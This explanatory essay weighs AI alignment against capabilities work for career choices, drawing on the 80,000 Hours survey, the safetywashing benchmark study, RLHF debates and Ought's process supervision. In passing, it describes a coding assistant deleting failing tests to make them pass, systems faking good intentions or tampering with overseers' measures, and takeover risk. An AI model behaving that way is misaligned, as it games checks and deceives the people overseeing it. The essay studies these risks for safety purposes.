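# Telling AI alignment organisations from companies that advance AI capabilities, when deciding where to work

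## What separates alignment work from capabilities work, and why does it matter for a job?

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Many researchers, including some of the people who run those companies, think such systems could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses them or because the systems pursue goals nobody intended. A field has grown up around preventing this, with jobs at nonprofit research groups, government institutes, university labs, and the companies that build the systems. People who want to help often find it hard to tell whether an employer's work makes AI safer or more powerful, and quite often it does both.

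The distinction matters when choosing a job because a well-intentioned engineer may add to the danger of AI by being good at her work. The argument is that making AI safe could take years, and faster AI progress leaves less time to do it. Not everyone accepts this argument, and those who do disagree about which jobs it rules out.

### The terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition, because people can check a system's output only if they can tell good output from bad. For example, an alignment researcher might read logs in which a user asked a coding assistant to make failing tests pass and it deleted the tests. She would then look for a change in training that stops this behaviour without teaching the model to hide it.

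AI safety is the wider aim of preventing severe harm from AI, and includes alignment, testing for dangers, security and governance. A security engineer who reduces the number of staff accounts that can copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could run elsewhere) is doing safety work but not alignment work, because the model's goals stay the same.

Capabilities work makes AI systems better at a wide range of tasks. For example, an engineer might compare two training runs to see whether a new way of adjusting a model's weights reaches the same accuracy with 10% less computing power. If it does, her employer can use the saved computing power to train a larger model.

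A frontier AI company builds the most capable general AI models of its time. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a regularly revised review by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders in summer 2024, and Mistral and xAI as contenders. The list changes as new models come out. Many people at such a company never work directly on a model. A recruiter, for example, may call candidates for the team that will train the next one.

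A capabilities-adjacent job is one that may advance capabilities, but that a person takes for another reason, such as safety work, skills, influence or a useful application. For example, a graduate who hopes to do safety research in two years might first work on speeding up the software that feeds data into a large training run. She takes the job to learn how engineers build large models, but her work also makes the next model arrive a little sooner.

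### A survey of people who disagree

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* addresses whether someone in her position should take such a job. The staff asked 22 people whom they thought best informed and knew to hold a range of views. Eleven answered, and 80,000 Hours published their answers anonymously and in full, with only minor edits. Ten of the answers were already out in the week of 10–16 October 2022, when a digest of forum posts, *EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary (10 − 16 Oct 22′)* (2022), listed the survey. The eleventh had arrived by 20 January 2023, the date of the audio version in Play Podcasts' episode list for *80k After Hours*. At least ten answers therefore predate ChatGPT, which came out at the end of November 2022, and their assumptions about the size of the industry are more dated than their reasoning.

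The digest sorted the ten early answers into two that mostly favoured taking such roles, four that said it depends, three mostly against and one strongly against. This split is weak evidence of opinion across the field. Even if the ten were a random sample from a large field, four leaning against would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to about 74%. The sample was also far from random, because 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask and half of those people did not answer. The question began "if you want to reduce AI risk", so it largely left out people who see no serious risk.

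Such a sample can show which considerations informed people thought important, and that people who shared the worry still reached opposite conclusions about jobs. 80,000 Hours claims only that the answers probably give a reasonable picture of the range of views. Anonymity lets an employee of a frontier company write frankly, but it also keeps readers from checking whether a reassuring answer comes from someone whose salary depends on the company.

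### The argument from lost time

AI systems may one day become capable enough to do irreversible harm if their goals are wrong or the wrong people control them. Before then, researchers have to find out how to align such systems, and companies and governments have to put security and rules in place. Work that makes systems more capable leaves less time for these preparations, so it can raise the chance of a catastrophe whatever the worker intended. In its review of frontier companies, 80,000 Hours calls this simple argument very powerful and a big reason against working at them.

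*AI risk intro 2*, an introduction to the field posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without having solved alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time. Customers don't want a product that misbehaves, but a chatbot can sell by being agreeable and mostly right, even if it is not trustworthy in situations where nobody can check it.

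A better reply is that alignment research goes faster with more capable systems to study, so building them sooner is no loss. Expert 3, one of the survey's numbered respondents, answers with an example about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as able as people across most intellectual work. In the example, humanity would survive for five years after inventing AGI before somebody used it to destroy everything, and some alignment problem would take 20 years to solve without an AGI to study but 10 years with one.

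If progress before and after AGI simply adds up, researchers must solve half of the problem before AGI arrives, because the five years afterwards are only enough for the other half, even though having the AGI to study doubles their speed. At the earlier rate of a twentieth of the problem a year, the first half takes ten years. If AGI is twelve years away, they finish with a little time to spare. If capabilities work shortens that to eight years, they solve 40% beforehand and 50% afterwards, which leaves a tenth of the problem unsolved when time runs out.

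Expert 3's numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show how the argument could reverse. If a twentieth of the problem is solved in each year before AGI and a tenth in each year after it, losing one year before AGI is worthwhile if it adds more than six months afterwards. Some defenders of faster progress claim that roughly this trade is possible.

### What the argument takes for granted

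The argument assumes that the risk is serious, that extra time is useful, and that one person's work makes a difference. People who reject any of these assumptions reach different conclusions about where to work, often without disputing the rest.

*EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary (10 − 16 Oct 22′)* summarises reasons to doubt the basic case for AI risk from Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI. An AI system's goals might differ slightly from human goals and still be close enough, or they might be too short-term to make seizing power worthwhile. People using less independent AI tools might remain more powerful than any single AI system. Grace also points out that corporations pursue goals, are hard to align and are far more capable than any individual, yet hardly anyone considers them a threat to human survival. A reader persuaded by these points can judge a job at a frontier AI company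 much like any other technology job, by how the products help and harm people.

The main counterargument about the value of time concerns what 80,000 Hours and others call a hardware overhang. If AI research slows while the world's stock of computing power keeps growing, the eventual jump to very capable systems may be more sudden, because they could draw on so much unused power. Progress now would allow a slower and more closely watched period later, which is the trade-off in Expert 3's arithmetic. The argument works only if the stock of chips would keep growing even if AI research slowed. That is far from obvious, since AI companies are the reason for much of the chip-building. 80,000 Hours also notes that OpenAI's use of the argument fit poorly with its chief executive, Sam Altman, pursuing large ventures in computing power.

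Expert 4 in the 80,000 Hours survey thinks an earlier AGI would also mean fewer groups building one at the critical moment, which is good, but less time for alignment and governance work and for careful people to rise to senior posts. Expert 4 is unsure whether it helps that world politics would have less time to change. Expert 11 cares most about whether the first two to five companies to build AGI can deal with each other and the public in good faith. On that view, a capabilities job that builds trust between companies can be worth taking even if it brings AGI forward by some months.

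Expert 10 thinks one engineer or researcher usually has a small effect that other benefits can easily outweigh, while Expert 9 thinks the best ones account for a large share of all progress. Both can be right about different people, but neither gives a measurement. A person can accept the rest of the argument and still decide that her own contribution is too small to worry about.

### Differential progress

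Someone who accepts all three premises need not conclude that AI research should stop. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for differential technological development, which means slowing the technologies that raise risk and speeding up those that lower it. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Differential progress*, he offered this as an alternative to slowing all technology. The entry's own term also covers progress that isn't technological. The order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as how fast they are developed. In a passage quoted in the forum's page *Differential technological development*, Bostrom says that getting nanotechnology before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), gives the more familiar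 example of developing low-emission technology sooner to limit climate change.

For AI this means that what counts is whether safety advances relative to capabilities. A rough formula helps to pin down what people are disagreeing about. Say a project brings alignment research forward by *s* months and brings dangerous capabilities nearer by *c* months. The project lowers risk if

*s* > *k* × *c*

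where *k* is the number of months of alignment progress needed to make up for one month of lost time. Counting alignment research alone, *k* is about 1, because a lost month is a month of research that never takes place. But time also buys laws, security and international agreements, and these push *k* up. If speed brings benefits of its own, such as fewer competitors at the end or a smaller overhang, they pull it down. A project with *s* at two months and *c* at one month looks good to somebody who puts *k* at 1 and harmful to somebody who puts it at 3, even though the two agree about everything the project does.

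Expert 1 encourages many people early in their careers to take jobs at AI companies, but says this advice would probably change for someone highly confident that a month of capabilities progress does much more harm than a month of alignment research does good (a high *k* in the formula). Expert 3 seems to assume a high *k*, and advises people as a rule not to advance capabilities. Expert 3 still allows an exception for advances that follow necessarily from the slowest, most sequential parts of alignment research, if the team keeps them private.

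Nobody can measure *s* or *c* precisely either. The usual example is RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. 80,000 Hours thinks it has helped people control models and has arguably also sped up the whole field. So neither a safety purpose nor a side effect on capabilities is enough to determine the balance between *s* and *c*.

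### Research, organisations and roles

The formula applies to a project, but a person choosing work is usually looking at an employer's name or a job description. A piece of research, an organisation and a single role are separate things to judge, and the verdict on one can differ from the verdict on another.

Two jobs at the same company can differ in whether they reduce risk. A frontier company's researchers might publish a method for detecting when a model misreports what it has done. If other laboratories adopt the method and it does little to make models more capable, the research favours safety. But if the company spends most of its money on training a stronger model, and two rivals hurry to match it, the organisation as a whole may well be shortening the time available for safety work. If it then hires a security engineer to protect the weights from theft and a salesperson whose contracts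 will help pay for the next training run, only the engineer will spend her days reducing risk.

Expert 9 warns that some organisations that talk a lot about safety have large teams accelerating capabilities, publicly or privately, while some that safety-minded people often criticise have teams that genuinely care about alignment. This is a reason to look at the team and the type of work as well as the organisation.

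The employer still matters, but how much depends on the role. 80,000 Hours would guess that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is, while working in its communications department does good only if the company's success does. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try for other roles instead, and a role can change after someone accepts it. Applicants who are satisfied with a company's research and leadership therefore still have to find out what they would do there day to day and who could reassign them.

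## Can a piece of research be classed as safety or capabilities?

Nobody can directly measure how far a project advances safety or capabilities, so people classify research using indirect tests. Some answer a questionnaire about the project, and some calculate correlations across many models. Others ask which obstacle the work removes, or who will get to read the results. These tests can give different results for the same work, as they do for RLHF.

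### A checklist for one project

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, wrote a 15-question sheet for researchers to fill in about their own papers. The first eight questions cover how the work might reduce existential risks, which are risks that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. The next six cover the safety-capabilities balance, meaning whether the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. Researchers answer questions 9 and 10 in writing, and tick a box for each of questions 11 to 14 if the answer is yes:

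- 9: How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities?
- 10: In what way could it hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks?
- 11: Does it make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on?
- 12: Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness or carrying out clear instructions?
- 13: Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict how good people are at the skill in question?
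- 14: Does it advance safety along with, or as a result of, advancing other capabilities or the study of AI?

A tick is evidence against the project, but not conclusive evidence. Question 13 is based on an analogy between people and future models. If better-educated people reliably do better at a skill, more capable models will probably acquire it too, without help from safety researchers.

Hendrycks and Mazeika fill in a sheet for adversarial training, a method for protecting image classifiers from attackers, who can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels very slightly. In adversarial training, a program searches for the most damaging small changes and trains the network on the altered pictures. For question 9, they answer that the method improves safety by making models harder to fool, but reduces capabilities by making them less accurate on ordinary pictures and considerably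 more expensive to train. For question 10, they mention that other researchers have used adversarial training to improve the general performance of language models. They regard this as a one-off gain with little room for more, and tick none of the four boxes.

The drawbacks that improve adversarial training's balance between safety and capabilities count against it in question 8 of the sheet. Question 8 is whether an approach trades off strongly against capabilities or economic value, since companies under competitive pressure will avoid one that does. The answer for adversarial training is yes, and Hendrycks and Mazeika note that most real uses of image classification do without it. Research with an excellent balance can therefore have little practical effect.

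A bigger weakness is that researchers grade their own work. Another worked sheet covers Hendrycks and Mazeika's own project, a set of text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments faster, the team modified a widely used software library to generate text more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge on the sheet that this contributes to capabilities research, but they leave the box for question 12 empty because other tools already gave similar speed-ups. They are probably right, though they had a stake in the answer.

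Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers report both how much a method improves its safety goal and how it affects general performance. For example, more accurate image classifiers tend to be better at anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs unlike those in the training data, so a higher detection score may only reflect a better classifier. Some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy, and these do improve safety relative to capabilities.

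One objection is that researchers must advance capabilities to study the dangers of future systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that the rest of the field will supply better models anyway. The post *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* offers some evidence. It used a language model to grade 477 papers and posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025. By this grading, 13 (2.7%) needed a frontier model for their central result. Stronger models helped with another 157 (32.9%) but were not essential. The share that needed a frontier model was higher among the most-cited quarter (7.3%) and in work on controlling and monitoring untrusted models (8.9%).

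The grading is rough: the author labelled ten papers by hand and agreed with the language model on only five, although none of the disagreements concerned frontier dependence. The data also leave out unpublished work inside companies, where dependence on frontier models is likely to be highest. A model that is behind the frontier today may also have been at the frontier two years ago. Work that got no material help from stronger models made up 88% of the sample before 2023 and 61% in 2023, after capable chat models had arrived. Earlier capabilities progress therefore helped safety research, even if few projects needed the newest model.

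### How the safetywashing study worked

A safety score that rises whenever models become more capable is a poor guide to whether safety research is succeeding. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how many safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) have this problem. The title is their word for presenting work as safety research when it mainly improves, or merely tracks, general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika were among the authors, so the study extends their earlier argument and is not an independent check on it. It had three steps:

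1. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language. They put the scores in a table *B* with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that all benchmarks were on the same scale. They did the same for 27 base models, which have had pretraining only.
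2. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. If *PC*₁ is the list of weights, the capabilities score of model *i* is (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ, the weighted sum of its row. This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.
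3. Finally they took the same models' scores on a safety benchmark, reversed where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated how closely the safety ranking matched the capabilities ranking.

The measure in the last step is Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* models without ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

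Suppose five models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a test of truthfulness gives them safety ranks 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5. Two models differ by one place each, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the rank correlation ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A test of resistance to manipulation gives the same models ranks 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3. The differences are 3, 1, 2, 2 and 2, so Σ*d*² is 22 and ρ is 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. A company could probably raise its truthfulness score just by training a more capable model, but the added capability would be no reason to expect a better score for resisting manipulation.

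Five models are far too few for a real study. They can rank in 120 orders, and five of those give a correlation of at least 0.9, so chance alone would produce a correlation that high about 4% of the time.

### What it found

Capabilities benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675 on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to tell apart from a capabilities benchmark. Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.4 low. Their main results for chat models were:

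| Safety area | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Human preferences ("alignment") | MT-Bench 0.79; Chatbot Arena 0.62 |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS (moral knowledge) 0.82; MACHIAVELLI (harmful and power-seeking conduct in games) −0.50; sycophancy −0.67 |
| Bias | BBQ Ambiguous −0.37; CrowS-Pairs 0.29; Discrim-Eval 0.33 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA 0.81 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that outperform their supervisors) | GPQA 0.78; QuALITY 0.89 |
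| Calibration (knowing how likely one is to be right), compared with accuracy | Brier score 0.96; RMS calibration error 0.20 |
| Robustness to altered or misleading text | ANLI 0.82; AdvGLUE 0.66; AdvGLUE++ 0.46 |
| Robustness to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) | Three attacks, −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | Biological −0.88; chemical −0.81; cyber −0.86 |

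Around half of the benchmarks were closely related to capabilities. It is hard to guess which ones from the name of the area, because more capable models know more about ethics and cope better with misleading text, but they don't cope better with jailbreaks, and they flatter users more. They also know more that would help someone build a weapon. Training a larger model therefore raises some safety scores and lowers others, and may increase or reduce overall risk.

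Ren and colleagues advise anyone who publishes a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capabilities, and to design benchmarks that measure safety separately from capabilities. They ask developers not to claim progress on safety unless safety has improved relative to capabilities. In a short summary of *Safetywashing*, called *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, they advise researchers to concentrate on problems that scaling alone won't solve. This is a sensible default, but a rank correlation only describes how models rank against each other. All of them could still fail a test badly, and a problem that shrinks with scale may not shrink soon enough.

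The study also suggests why capabilities work gets called safety research. People tend to count a paper as safety research if it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. Companies that want to look responsible report scores that track capabilities. Grant applicants describe capabilities work in terms funders like. A job applicant therefore can't judge what a team's research does from the team's name.

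### Newer models

The models in the study are now old, but later tests mostly support its finding that greater capability does not reliably make a model safer, though results vary by benchmark. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general quality. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scored 15 recent models on how they deal with human rights in people's lives. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 lower.

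A safety score can also improve mainly because a model has become more capable. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) studies models that write plans for robots. The share of workable plans rose from 0.5% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 52.5% for one with 405 billion, while a measure of safety awareness rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. Multiplying the two gives a rough rate of safe, workable plans, which rose from 0.2% to 27%. Nearly all of that increase comes from the larger model's greater ability to produce workable plans.

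By contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests models that operate a computer over long tasks, found that models that follow instructions better tend to act more safely. The pattern is clearest for proprietary models, perhaps because their developers give them more safety training. The comparison excludes runs that failed to execute, so it avoids the problem with the robot plans.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such results depend on the sample. One of its tests measures how often a model recognises a harmless record of an agent's actions as harmless. Scores on this test correlated with scores on a standard knowledge test at 0.85 among the first nine models, but at only 0.16 among 20. Another kind of safety, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, correlated with capability at −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40. Ren and colleagues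 tested only 26 chat models, so their figures of 0.8 and above deserve more trust than the ones near the 0.4 line.

### From a benchmark to a technique

A correlation across models describes the benchmark, so to find out what a technique does, researchers have to apply it to one model and compare the results before and after. Suppose a new training method raises a model's TruthfulQA score from 50% to 60% and leaves all 12 capabilities benchmarks unchanged. If the test captures something that matters for safety, the method has improved the balance between safety and capabilities, even though TruthfulQA correlates with capabilities at 0.81. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A method can improve an uncorrelated score without making anyone safer.

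They accept that some scores work well for comparing methods on a single model but badly for comparing different models. Their example is the Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy. But they doubt that people will stick to a rule of keeping the model fixed. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers are under pressure to raise the score however they can, and training a more capable model is often the easiest way. Researchers studying image corruption, for example, started with metrics that controlled for general ability and later drifted away from them.

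Even a careful before-and-after comparison measures a technique's effect only on the model tested. It cannot show whether the technique will attract customers or investors, or give competitors ideas. An organisation's effect also depends on its products, hiring and influence on rivals, which the comparison does not measure.

### The dispute over RLHF

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if it were writing an exam paper. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second rates highly. This makes it much more likely to do what the user asked and to refuse some harmful requests.

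It also makes the model much easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI, argued in January 2023 that research on it had been good on balance. He saw RLHF as a simple method that researchers needed to try before they could find its faults and build something better. He thought that avoiding it would have slowed progress for a while and led to a more abrupt jump later. Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey adds that aligning a language model makes it more useful but barely improves its understanding of the world, which people generally see as a key source of misalignment risk. More useful models can then help with safety research.

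Hendrycks and Mazeika are more sceptical. Users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences across summarisation, question-answering and coding can amount to making models generally more intelligent. RLHF would get a tick for question 12 on their sheet, which mentions helpfulness and following clear instructions, and probably for question 11 too. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather have models learn lasting human values, such as knowledge and friendship, than preferences about tasks. The correlation of 0.79 for MT-Bench, a test of how well answers match human preferences, supports their suspicion. Some base models also did better on it than many chat models.

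Critics also worry that a successful chatbot draws money and talent into the race to build the next model. Expert 5, without naming RLHF, condemns any work that makes AI companies look very profitable or gets more people excited to enter the field. Expert 8 notes that even work that only improves safety can increase the danger if it hides signs of later alignment problems or encourages a company to deploy a model it would otherwise have held back. RLHF may do both, because it rewards answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers.

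Some evidence points to side effects, but it is hard to interpret. Ren and colleagues found calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. Sycophancy, which people often blame on RLHF, increased with capability at almost the same rate in both groups, so RLHF cannot be the whole explanation.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about what would have happened without RLHF. Companies could instead have trained models on example answers written by people. If that would soon have produced a product nearly as popular, RLHF sped up progress only slightly. If it would have taken another two years, RLHF did a lot of harm, unless Christiano is right that a delay would only have made later progress more sudden. Nobody knows how much of the safety benefit will carry over to systems that are too capable for people to judge. The evidence shows that RLHF advanced both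 alignment and capabilities, but not which effect was larger.

### Do interpretability findings help capabilities researchers?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network, such as which internal features make a model refuse a request. If they succeed, developers might be able to catch a model that is hiding its goals. But some people in alignment worry about publishing this work, because a capabilities researcher who reads how a network stores facts or performs a calculation may see how to build a better one. They think interpretability is still far from a method that would work reliably on a system smarter than its developers, so it may give capabilities researchers useful ideas long before it improves safety.

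Defenders reply that important capabilities advances have rarely come from detailed knowledge of a network's inner workings. The transformer, the design behind current language models, came largely from the wish to run more calculations in parallel. The Chinchilla result of 2022 corrected a mistake in earlier work on how performance grows with scale, and showed that developers were training models on too little data for their size. Many other improvements came from trial and error. With so many well-funded people trying to improve capabilities directly, it would be surprising if researchers with a different aim often found the improvements first.

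This record is reassuring about the past, but it comes from a period when interpretability did not work very well. If researchers learn to explain large models in full, the findings will be more useful to everyone, including people who want to make models more capable. The more someone expects the field to achieve, the more reason they have both to work in it and to worry about spillover. Someone who expects a breakthrough might reasonably ask a prospective employer what it would do with a finding that made training cheaper.

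### Does the work remove a bottleneck?

Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey thinks that the label "capabilities" is a poor guide to whether a project is good or bad, and asks instead whether the work removes a likely obstacle to general AI. The largest category of work that does so makes it cheaper to train large models that understand the world, through better architectures, training algorithms or hardware, or through lower-precision arithmetic. Most academic machine learning falls outside this category. Some efficiency work matters less than it seems because it only suits today's hardware or someone else is about to do the same thing.

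Expert 6 would avoid bottleneck work that has neither a clear benefit for alignment nor careful safeguards, even if it would help one's career. If a project aims at alignment but also affects a bottleneck, Expert 6 advises discussing it with others first and usually going ahead. Projects with only a distant connection to general AI, such as applying machine learning to a practical problem, need less scrutiny, and students should mostly choose whatever teaches them the most.

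RLHF does well on this test because it adds little to a model's understanding of the world, but badly on the checklist because it makes models more helpful. The results differ because only the checklist counts usefulness as a danger in itself. Expert 6 recognises that useful products can attract investment and so speed up the field indirectly, but lists this as a separate question. A researcher who asks only about technical bottlenecks would miss this effect.

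### Does publication change the answer?

The effect of a result also depends on who can use it. Publication can change whether a project does more good than harm, because it often increases the safety benefit much more than the harm from advancing capabilities, or the reverse. Suppose an alignment team needs a cheaper training method for its experiments. If it keeps the method private, alignment research gains two months and dangerous capabilities arrive half a month sooner. If it publishes, alignment research gains three months but dangerous capabilities arrive four months sooner, because every large company adopts the method. If a month of each counts equally, the project is beneficial only if the method stays private. Publishing a defence against jailbreaks is more likely to increase the benefit more than the harm, because the defence protects few people until other companies use it.

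Expert 5 makes the bluntest case for secrecy: "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." Expert 5 advises looking for an employer that will not advance state-of-the-art capabilities or release its models openly, and that ideally states clearly that its research will always stay closed. Expert 3 distrusts teams that promise to become secretive when it matters, because by then they will have published enough hints for others to follow. Some alignment organisations already restrict what they publish. Expert 11 says an employee who has an idea that would bring general AI six months closer should probably not tell even her employer.

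Expert 6 agrees that careful disclosure can reduce or perhaps eliminate the harm, but warns that these safeguards are brittle and also reduce the benefit to alignment. Safety researchers depend heavily on what others release. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* could identify the models used in 330 safety works, and 90% of those works used at least some open models. The safetywashing study also relied on open models. Secrecy also makes an employer harder to judge, because a candidate can't check the balance of work she isn't allowed to see. Expert 5's rule makes most sense for methods that make training more efficient. Applying it to everything would have prevented much of the existing safety research.

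### Is the distinction too blurred to use?

Expert 8 in the 80,000 Hours survey thinks the line between safety and capabilities is often too unclear to guide action. Work on interpretability, robustness and aligning current models could plausibly advance both. The line also changes over time. A few years before the survey, many people who worried about extreme risks thought interpretability and aligning existing models were of marginal value, but by 2022 many of them saw both as valuable long-term bets. Expert 8 expects the same to happen to some fields that now look like capabilities research, such as continuous learning, and would like safety-minded people to spread out across these fields.

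Some research is clearly safety or clearly capabilities, even though other cases are blurred. Adversarial training made classifiers less accurate, and a method that cuts the cost of pretraining by a tenth has no safety purpose unless someone gives it one. Expert 8 also says that companies deserve praise for favouring safety work over capabilities work, and that large funders should consider the balance between the two, which would be pointless if nobody could estimate it. Expert 9 thinks that much of the most promising alignment work has implications for capabilities, but that capabilities work rarely helps alignment, and then only by accident.

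Expert 2 thinks safety-minded people should not restrict themselves to the purer areas, because a complete solution will need the mixed ones too. Expert 2's example is amplification, in which people use AI assistance to supervise systems they could not judge unaided. Expert 2 thinks it is worth pursuing on balance, but is not highly confident. Ren and colleagues are much more suspicious of this area. The two scalable oversight benchmarks they tested correlate with capabilities at 0.78 and 0.89, and they complain that researchers increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for process supervision and for improving models' mathematics.

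## Was Ought an alignment organisation?

Ought was a small nonprofit research lab that built Elicit, an AI assistant for reading scientific papers, and described this as alignment work. A tool that reasons well about difficult questions could help people manage advanced AI, but could also help them build it sooner. Ought's staff discussed this openly with sceptics in 2022, and we can now check some of what they said against what has since happened to the product and the idea behind it.

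### From experiments to a product

Ought's mission was to "automate and scale open-ended reasoning". Reasoning is open-ended in this sense when nobody can quickly check whether the answer is right, for example when a government asks what a new policy will do over 20 years. Ought's first experiments used people instead of AI models to study how to divide hard problems into easier ones. It finished these experiments at the end of 2019 and then built the first version of Elicit, which helped forecasters record and update their predictions.

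The staff came to think that many forecasts lacked good research, not forecasting software. In 2021 they turned Elicit into a literature review tool that finds papers on a question and summarises their findings. Ought reported about 1,500 monthly users in April 2022. By August it had ten staff and roughly 10,000 monthly users.

### Why Ought considered this alignment work

Ought's central idea was factored cognition, which means splitting a long task into short ones that each make sense on their own, then combining the answers. People understand what each part of such a system does and can check or reward the steps of its reasoning, not only the final answer. This is usually called process supervision.

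Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts process-based systems with outcome-based ones, where training adjusts all the parts together to improve the final results. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, contains three neural networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training tuned all three jointly to predict which moves lead to high rewards, so this network need not represent the game in a way a person could follow. Someone using a process-based approach to decide whether to take iron supplements might list the relevant studies, discard those with unsuitable participants or a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. She can defend each step before she knows whether the supplements will help her.

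Ought had a near-term and a long-term argument for working on the process. The near-term argument was that models improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos. Developers can't wait to see how 30-year forecasts or AI policies turn out before training a model on them. So AI could become far better at distracting people than at helping them plan, unless developers find a way to split long tasks into short ones.

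The long-term argument is about alignment. Every measure of success is imperfect, so a very capable system trained on one may find it easier to deceive the people who apply the measure, or tamper with their instruments, than to do the job well. Ought thought this was less likely if developers train each part of the system only for its own small role, because no part then learns to pursue a high final score.

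Ought also described the main weakness of its plan. Developers can almost always improve a system on any one measure by training all its parts together, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. Systems trained this way had already beaten more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. Ought hoped that people would want an alternative if early advanced systems caused trouble, and it wanted a good one to exist by then. Its work would therefore help alignment only if systems made of understandable parts could roughly keep up with those trained as a whole.

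### A worked example

In August 2022 Ought answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Yonatan Cale asked for an example of a task for one of the small models, and Ought's *AMA* gives the question "Was this a double-blind study?" A trial is double-blind if neither the participants nor the researchers know who received which treatment. Ought divided this question into smaller ones, listed below starting with the narrowest. The right-hand column shows what a person could check.

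| Question | What a person can check |
|---|---|
| Does this paragraph state there was a placebo? | Whether the highlighted words say so |
| Which paragraphs relate to placebos? | Whether the search missed a relevant paragraph |
| Was there a placebo? | Whether the paragraphs, taken together, support the answer |
| Did the participants know if they were in the placebo group? | Whether the treatments looked alike and nobody told them |
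| Were the participants blinded? | Whether this follows from the answers above |
| Were the researchers blinded? | Whether the answer covers those who measured the results |
| Was this a double-blind study? | Whether these were the right questions to ask |

Suppose a trial report says that the control group took "identical capsules containing starch". A small model asked the narrowest question might answer yes with 95% confidence and highlight those words. A reader can check that answer in a few seconds without knowing anything about the model. A single large model asked the whole question might also answer yes, perhaps only because most trials in that journal are double-blind. Its answer would usually be right, but the reader would have to go through the paper to check it.

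Dividing a question into smaller ones can produce a wrong answer even if every small answer is correct. For example, a trial that compares two active drugs in identical capsules can be double-blind without a placebo, so a system that treats "no placebo" as "not blinded" will misclassify the trial. A reader who knows about trials can see the error in the list of questions and fix it. This is much harder for a question such as whether a proposed AI treaty would hold, because there is no agreed list of smaller questions that settles it. Ought acknowledged that it might overuse decomposition, and said that finding out where the method works was part of the research.

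### What Yonatan Cale asked

Cale first asked, "why do you think this won't kill us all?" He wrote that an AI that can plan its way through vague, complicated problems was exactly what people were afraid of. Ought replied that the danger comes from systems that can plan well but that nobody knows how to direct towards aligned thinking. It cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument that the easiest way to build very powerful AI probably leads to an AI takeover. That argument assumes that developers train the whole system on one feedback signal, which they cannot use to distinguish a system with good intentions from one that is faking them. Ought was trying to make this assumption about training false.

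Cale then asked whether the small models might themselves be misaligned. Ought thought this less likely, because a smaller model has less room to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. A narrow task also makes it easier to collect plenty of feedback and to test for specific failures. Ought did not expect to avoid all joint training, but thought that less of it would be safer. This argument is reasonable for the individual models but less reassuring about the whole system, which, as Cale also pointed out, might still carry out a badly chosen request very effectively.

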